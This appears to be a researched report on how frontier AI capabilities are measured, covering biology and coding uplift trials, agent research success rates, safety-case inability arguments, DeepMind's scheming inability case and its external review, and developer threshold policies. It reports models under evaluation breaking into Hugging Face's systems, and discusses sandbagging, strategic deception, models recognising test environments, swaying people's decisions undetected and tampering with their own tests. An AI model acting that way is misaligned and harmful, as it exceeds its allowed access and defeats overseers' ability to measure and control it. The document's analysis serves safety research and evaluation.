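More skilled users might have got more out of the same models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can sometimes identify a problem from a photograph. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, which a novice has little chance of noticing. Trained biologists would catch more of a model's mistakes, but the trial included none. The heaviest users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because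 it's easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

The models have also improved since then. One of the trial's designers, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier model launches during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, while a company typically has a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it. The designer suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. That works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it doesn't suit models that anyone can download.

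Even a modest gain could matter if enough people tried. Among 1,000 novices with a 6.6% chance of success, a 1.42-fold gain would turn 66 successes into about 94. But laboratory skill is only one obstacle to causing an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The actual result surprised most of the experts, and METR's author says several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the current risk.

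### Written tests and developers' own trials

The experts had reason to be surprised. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the Active Site trial, outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025 on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Novices do much better with AI when the work is on paper or on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices using AI models of about the same generation as Active Site's were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and novices with AI beat those experts on three of them.

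The interval for written work starts almost exactly where the interval for laboratory work ends. One figure measures accuracy on questions and the other measures completion of physical tasks, but the contrast is large enough to show that written scores are a poor guide to laboratory uplift. Part of the loss occurs before anyone enters a laboratory. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help, so the novices must have been ignoring good advice or failing to ask for it. Novices in a laboratory also have to carry out the advice they receive.

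Written tests used to be more useful for showing the limits of a capability. When models scored below experts, a company could argue that the models knew too little to help much. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so a high score doesn't show how much uplift a model provides.

Most of the trials that developers have run themselves are small and end with a written plan. In a 2024 trial of GPT-4, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some with the model and some without, and found small gains that weren't statistically significant. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude without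 safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

In an April 2026 trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than a control group of six. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

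None of the 12 biologists wrote a complete protocol, but by the exact method for repeated failures, up to 22% of such biologists could still be able to write one with the model's help. The average also understates the danger, because an attacker needs only one good protocol. The best one here had two critical failures and was no better than the best from an older model, Opus 4.6.

Groups this small give noisy results. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 in an earlier trial with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this, but luck could also explain the difference, and so could the schedule, since the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

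Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures, so poor prompting by users probably wasn't what limited the model's performance in this task. The same model scored 57% on a written virology test with images, on which experts averaged 22%. Even a perfect protocol would leave the laboratory work to do, which Anthropic describes as difficult for experts.

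### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, tests also made AI look more useful to programmers than it was. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, as Lee notes. METR then ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. They expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

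This result doesn't conflict with the test scores. These developers knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than the newcomers whose completion times METR uses to measure the length of its test tasks. They also had to explain the task to the AI and check its work, which takes time that a trial includes but a test of the model alone does not.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably was speeding developers up by then, but considers the new figures very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

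The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

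A trial can badly understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts the time by 80% on three of them and by 5% on the rest. Across all ten, it saves 27.5% of the time. If the developer leaves the three tasks with the largest savings out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 5%.

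*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this variation in METR's data. The average time saving was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. These figures also leave out the tasks that developers held back. METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on the real speedup, so they should not be used as an upper limit on how much AI can help.

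### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies can also observe models at work without running an experiment. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks unaided. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that work that looks finished can contain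 mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

OpenAI acknowledged that some of the increase might come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports. For example, if agents succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and monitoring grows from a fifth to two-fifths of the delegated work with serving code making up the rest, overall success rises from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation can also make the agents' improvement look smaller than it is, because researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder work.

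Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that figures like these show how far tests exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

Some of this gap arises because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from an index that combines many tests, rather than direct measurements of time horizons. The longest 80% horizon on Naam's chart of METR's measurements is Mythos Preview's, at four hours, or 15 times the OpenAI figure.

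OpenAI and METR may also be measuring hours differently. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. If OpenAI's estimates assume the speed of its own researchers, a task it puts at 16 minutes could count as up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. Naam replies that the gaps are much more than tenfold.

The gap also looks larger at an 80% success rate than it would at 50%. If the tasks behind OpenAI's two October figures are placed in the middle of their ranges, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's curve through those points gives an 80% horizon close to Naam's 16 minutes. The same curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, roughly a twelfth of the 27 hours METR reported for the best public models. Most of that twelvefold difference could come from the difference between experts and newcomers. These estimates are rough, because two points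 are too few to check whether the curve fits.

High success rates are especially hard to reach in real work because some requests are impossible as written. If 15% of tasks are too vague to complete or depend on broken tools, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for such problems, but it is uncertain how large the adjustment should be.

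Part of the gap is probably real, because test designers need tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other people, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported in September that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

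*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by a team led from Princeton, describes a more direct test of such work. The team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the researchers who wrote the originals to review the agents' papers. They rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and they spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two attempts are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail. A scaffold that stopped the agents from giving up early might have done better.

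Test scores therefore overstate how much of a researcher's job a company can hand over to an AI. They may be a better guide to dangerous tasks that resemble tests, such as breaking into a network, where the goal is clear and the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but there was no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident", as quoted in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). OpenAI (2026) asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the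 models' behaviour independently.

The Hugging Face breach set a lower bound on the model's capability through an attack on a real company, rather than a task suite, and the company's staff detected and stopped it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats the breach as a sign that models are getting better at complex, multistep attacks, particularly without the usual safeguards.

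Fortune (2026) reports that most of the models' 17,600 actions failed. A researcher who delegates work would find that failure rate intolerable, but it didn't prevent the intrusion. Low reliability in office work is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do damage.

### What a quiet period shows

The public learned from OpenAI that its models were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A criminal would have kept quiet, so incidents that companies cause by accident may be easier to trace to a particular model than deliberate attacks.

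An AI attack appears in a public record only if the victim notices it, recognises that AI was involved and tells people. Suppose victims notice half of all such attacks, recognise AI in a fifth of those and publish half of the cases they recognise. Only 5% of attacks would then become public. If a year passes with no reports, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about three expected reports, which is compatible with about 60 attacks.

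Even a year in which no attacks occurred is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if hardly anyone tried to use it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out some attack and, if it can, a 10% chance that someone will use it to do so within a year. A year without an attack lowers the probability that the model has the ability only to about 47%. If evaluators knew that 100 competent people had tried and failed, they could lower it much further. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search its records for such attempts, although it may not recognise all of them. It has no such records when people download a model and run it themselves.

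## Arguing in a safety case that a model lacks a capability

To claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer has to combine test scores, expert judgement and assumptions about attackers, because none of these is enough alone. Engineers in other industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and aviation, carmaking and other fields followed.

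### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A common way to write a safety case uses claims, evidence and arguments, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model can't help a novice break into a power station". Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as a test score. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence, or narrower claims, to the claim they support.

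*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) mostly uses two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into parts, so "the model poses no hacking risk" becomes a list of attacks the model can't carry out. This works only if the list is complete. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a similar testable one, so "the model can't find flaws in real software" becomes "the model fails this set of practice tasks". This works only if the practice tasks are similar enough to finding flaws in real software. In a safety case, the developer has to state these conditions as separate claims, called side-claims.

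A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is accurate. If a model scores badly on a hacking test, one defeater is that it may have done so on purpose. The developer should answer each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers who publish some low scores and conclude that a model is safe already make this kind of argument, but leave out its supporting claims. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that writing the argument out lets people see exactly where they disagree and makes it easier to identify how the argument might fail for future systems.

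### Inability arguments and the safety margin

There are several reasons why a robber might not steal a diamond. The robber might be a baby, or in jail, or honest, or the head of a security firm might vouch that the diamond is safe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use this comparison to introduce four ways of arguing that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference to a trusted AI adviser. An inability argument says that the system couldn't cause the harm even if its developer removed every restriction. It usually rests on five claims:

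1. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them can't do the dangerous thing either.
2. The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
4. The model will still be unable to do the tasks later in its period of use, even if it learns or people modify it.
5. The red team is about as good as the users, and the model itself, at finding ways to cause harm.

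Only the second claim is a test result. Clymer and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand well when the third claim holds. They also say that red teams will inevitably miss some routes to harm, which is why the fifth claim only compares red teams with their opponents.

A safety margin makes up for some of this uncertainty. The margin is the gap between what the model can do and the lowest level of capability that would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. Their example of a wide margin is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its testers surely didn't elicit everything it could do, but no plausible improvement in prompts or scaffolds would have made it capable of causing a catastrophe.

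Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours. Better elicitation might raise a measured horizon 2.5-fold, and new scaffolds might double it again after the model is deployed. The true horizon could then be five times the measured one, so the argument works only for models with measured horizons below 20 hours. It would hold easily for a model measured at one hour, even if the testers had underestimated both factors, but it could fail for a model measured at 19 hours if they had underestimated either factor even slightly.

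### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute now called AISI wrote a full inability argument for hacking. The top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet calculate such a risk reliably. How much risk to accept is also a value judgement that tests can't settle.

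Goemans and colleagues first divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. These cover every possible attack by definition, but developers can only test for conventional ones. For novel attacks, the developer presents plans to watch for them, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. They list two defeaters: the harm might come faster than the response, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

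This branch goes furthest beyond the data. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for attaching evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument connecting the two. Such an argument would be hard to make. A good monitoring plan may limit the damage from a new kind of attack, but it isn't evidence that the model can't invent one.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in the systems that run critical infrastructure. The developer needs to test at least the easiest risk models, on the assumption that an AI model that can't carry out those attacks can't carry out harder ones. That assumption isn't always safe, since GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the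 Medium ones in Irregular's tests. The list may also be incomplete, because governments keep some methods of attack secret.

The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. In the template these are two sets of practice hacking tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The model passes the safety check if it can't raise the non-expert to the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". To find the score that matches this level, the developer has to measure how well real non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The argument goes beyond this data when it applies results from practice tasks to real systems and results from paid volunteers to motivated criminals. Goemans and colleagues add that a company under commercial pressure may pick tasks that its model does badly on, so they suggest having outsiders check the choice.

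The developer next chooses the test set-ups. The model might work alone with tools, work with hints from an evaluator, or help a human volunteer. Testing only with volunteers would miss an attacker skilled enough to build an agent that does better than a person typing questions. The developer has to assume that the chosen set-ups include the ones attackers would use.

The lowest-level claim in the argument is that the model scored below the apprentice level in this set-up. The data can support this directly, though testers still need to check for bugs. The score shows inability only if the testers brought out enough of the model's skill. Goemans and colleagues consider two ways they could fail to do so: they may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have been sandbagging. The paper assumes, without offering evidence, that no other failures are important. When the concern is the most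 capable attackers, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work yields little. A state might still do better, because it may have a private collection of software flaws to train on.

Their remedy for gaps in elicitation is to set the threshold lower, which widens the margin. This helps with mistakes near the bottom of the argument, such as a weak scaffold, but does little for mistakes near the top, such as an overlooked risk. For example, a model that scores far below the threshold for finding software flaws could still be dangerously good at writing deceptive emails, if nobody listed that risk. The argument was easier to make for GPT-2 partly because it was weak at everything.

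The template treats every claim as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. To reach 99%, each claim would have to be about 99.9% likely. If a claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe.

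### Google DeepMind's inability case for scheming

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm inside the company by scheming. A team of six then reviewed the safety case, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the result in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it can work out and use facts about its own circumstances. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, so DeepMind concluded that it lacked the abilities it would need.

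If both abilities are necessary, it is enough to show that the model lacks one of them. Suppose DeepMind was 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked situational awareness. If errors in the two judgements were independent, DeepMind could be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one ability. But sandbagging or a poor scaffold would make both sets of tests unreliable. If the two judgements were always wrong together, the second set of tests would add nothing and the figure would stay at 90%.

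Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a later model, which solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Google called this approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for how much risk it would accept. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

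### The external review

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had little contact with the developer, unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. To offset the bias of people defending their own work, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to establish its conclusion and don't have to show that harm will occur.

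One counter-case concerns the tests. The reviewers found no argument that ruled out sandbagging, although DeepMind had listed it as a limitation. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked for essentially the same thing, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others counted weakly against it. A model might also fail an awareness test because it is bad at using tools, or because it notices its situation but doesn't act on it, so failing doesn't show that the model lacks awareness.

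The reviewers also hold that black-box tests, which examine a system's behaviour but not its inner workings, can't alone justify a decision with such high stakes. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

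Another counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers reply that models work faster than people, can produce more than anyone can check, and may run as many copies that all make the same mistake. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The reviewers also point out that an argument relying on supervision is partly a control argument. If Google supervises the model less closely, the model needs less stealth to do harm, and the old test results no longer support the conclusion.

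The reviewers cite two accidents as evidence that ordinary supervision can fail. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. Neither involved stealth. Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion minimum the reviewers used for severe economic harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. The CrowdStrike crash was an accident rather than scheming, but it is still a fair example because DeepMind's top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was not limited to scheming.

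The last counter-case is that DeepMind offered evidence about the model but none about the organisation around it. Developers update models often, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. A model that works inside the company might be able to tamper with the software that tests it. The safety case also did not commit Google to keeping its supervision strong when weaker supervision would be cheaper.

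The reviewers graded the evidence in words rather than likelihood ratios, because they thought the ratios would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities these tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. The tests should make a reader only somewhat more confident in DeepMind's conclusion.

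Most of their recommendations to developers are about making a case specific enough to check:

- State which decision the case supports, what counts as severe harm, and whether "the model" includes its scaffold, tools and memory.
- Explain how the testers chose the pass marks and guarded against sandbagging, and why the results should carry over to real use.
- Say how long the case is valid and what would invalidate it.
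- Give a measure of the risk from each unanswered defeater and explain why it is acceptable.
- Let trusted reviewers run tests and see records of the model's work, and answer their objections over several rounds.

DeepMind played a small part in the exchange, clarifying its top claim before the project and having a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers came to understand that DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The whole claim then depends on oversight, which makes the criticism of oversight more important.

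The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research, and they judged it by the standards for a release. Some of their criticisms, such as the complaint about the missing hazard log, would be harsh for a research paper. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said the gaps reflect the state of the field.

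### Sound for weak models, or never adequate?

AISI wrote in August 2024 that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were sufficient. In its article on the cyber template, AISI also calls this a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. Clymer and colleagues rate the best inability arguments as strong enough on their own to bring the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level.

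Safety engineers are much less satisfied. Feakins and colleagues say no other safety-critical industry would let a developer test a finished product, find no problem and declare it safe. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the case for its safety. Some people who write inability arguments are cautious too. Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketched one in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) but said they weren't claiming that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

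The comparison with aircraft is weakest for very limited models. An airliner always has enough energy to kill everyone on board, so its safety has to come from its design and upkeep. In an inability argument, developers claim that the system lacks that kind of power. Nobody needs three billion trials to be confident that GPT-2 can't take over a power grid, because everything else people know about GPT-2 supports that conclusion. AI developers also can't work out a system's abilities from its specification, as aircraft designers can. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a model can do after training it. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing, though they can add evidence from earlier stages, such as what dangerous material they kept out of the training data.

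Inability arguments have been adequate for some models, mainly because those models fell well short of dangerous capability. A developer has to show that this margin exists, and DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't. It had few human scores for comparison, and DeepMind itself called its thresholds somewhat arbitrary, so readers couldn't tell how far the model was from being dangerous. The reviewers' criticism of that case therefore holds even if its conclusion was true.

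### Why inability arguments expire

The margin shrinks as models improve. In the illustration above, the argument works for models with measured horizons below 20 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer whose best model measures one hour will reach that limit in about 16 months, even if the danger threshold and the quality of the tests stay the same. AISI also says that people should become less confident in the argument as scores approach the threshold, because small doubts about the tests and the threshold start to matter.

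Developers can't avoid this by improving only the harmless abilities. Clymer and colleagues rate the scalability of inability arguments as weak, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning money and copying itself online. DeepMind's reviewers add that planning, creativity and an understanding of other people's beliefs are useful in a product but also help with stealth. The company is therefore working to add abilities that its safety case depends on the model lacking. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors over about four months, but the reviewers objected that DeepMind hadn't tied this period to anything measurable.

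Test results are also harder to trust for stronger models. GPT-2 couldn't have sandbagged, so its testers could ignore the possibility. Google checked Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts and found no sandbagging, but the model sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the newer model of that name shows much more of this awareness. He also reports that Google, in its safety summary, says it can't rule out that the model has reached several of Google's thresholds.

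In hacking, the margin disappeared quickly. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's test, but none of the 13 in a harder second version, with 75 attempts at each. Google concluded that the model had passed an early-warning threshold but not the critical level, and kept safeguards in place as a precaution. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest practice network in all 12 of its attempts. No developer could plausibly fill in the cyber template for that model, two years after Goemans and colleagues published it.

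Once a developer can't rule out a capability, it needs a different argument for safety. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024), Grosse explored some candidate arguments and warned that it wasn't yet obvious how to rule out certain threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now includes a level of stealth and situational awareness at which the company can no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. At that level, Google assesses how likely the model is to misbehave and how well Google's defences work, including when its own staff use the model.

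These replacements usually still contain an inability claim. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model and its users can't get past the safeguards, rather than that the model can't cause harm. The developer has to support that claim with red-teaming, proxy tasks and elicitation, and it too becomes harder to defend as models improve.

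## What company policies and regulators accept as proof of a limit

Two developers can get the same test scores for a model and make opposite decisions about it, because their policies require proof of different things. A developer using a rule-in standard adds stronger safeguards once the evidence shows that the model has a dangerous capability, while one using a rule-out standard adds them unless the evidence shows that the model lacks it. The two standards lead to different decisions when a model hasn't reached the danger threshold in any test but might reach it with better elicitation.

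The choice of a standard of proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let M be the harm from releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards, and R the harm from restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model has the lower expected harm whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above R/(R + M). If M is 99 times R, that threshold is 1%. A developer who believes that M is far larger than R should therefore want something close to a rule-out standard.

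### Precautionary ratings

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 let the company release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it said it hadn't established that the model had passed the threshold for helping people make biological and similar weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and tighter security for the model's weights.

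OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had outlined its preparations in June, as its models approached that threshold.

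A year later, OpenAI was still "treating" its new models as High in biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed a virology test (55.5%, with a pass mark of 31%) and a test of unpublished laboratory procedures (48%, with a pass mark of 36.4%), but failed a test of finding errors in published procedures (43.5%, with a pass mark of 54%). Under a rule-in standard, a developer could have cited the failed test as a reason to wait before treating the model as High.

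OpenAI also scores refusals in a way that suits a rule-out standard. On a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, it reports what a model would score if every refusal counted as correct. GPT-5.4 scored 65% without this adjustment and 83.8% with it, compared with 80% for the experts. The higher figure accounts for any correct answers the model might have withheld by refusing, but not for improvements that better prompts or tools might bring.

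A precautionary rating does not show that a model has the capability in question, though people can easily misread it that way. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 shows that the company had become less sure of a limit on the model's capability, and it would have made the same decision if the model had turned out to be harmless.

### The wording in force in late 2026

What counts as reaching a threshold varies between policies, and sometimes within a single document. The table paraphrases the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the definitions OpenAI applied to its 2026 models.

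| Threshold | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapons | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It is "plausible" that the model could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
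| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double speed, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal |

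A model can reach Anthropic's sabotage threshold if sabotage is plausible, even if no one has demonstrated it. Anthropic's weapons threshold requires an actual ability but doesn't specify how sure the company must be that the model has it. OpenAI's definitions don't specify how sure it must be either, but the company has acted when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a given level.

Anthropic's policy recommends that once a model passes a threshold, its developer make "a strong argument" that the model won't lead to catastrophe. For known types of weapons, the developer has to show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the product or stealing the weights. But this recommendation is for the entire industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the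 original policy was firmer, with Anthropic committing to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's first policy also set a numerical safety margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with how efficiently the training uses it. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field hadn't been designed to establish the buffer. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step.

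A "strong argument" is more flexible than a number, but it gives outsiders less to check. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a flexible standard the company can change at any time depends on trust. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment and that it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

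### A survey of 16 staff

By early 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. In February, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold for automating AI research, but warned that ruling out that capability was becoming harder and more subjective. As a precaution, it published a separate report on whether the model might commit sabotage.

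The main evidence about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

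Eleven of the 16 people chose it. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

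METR's most serious objection was that the survey's lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%. A developer who ought to act at a 1% risk can't tell from such an answer whether to act. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

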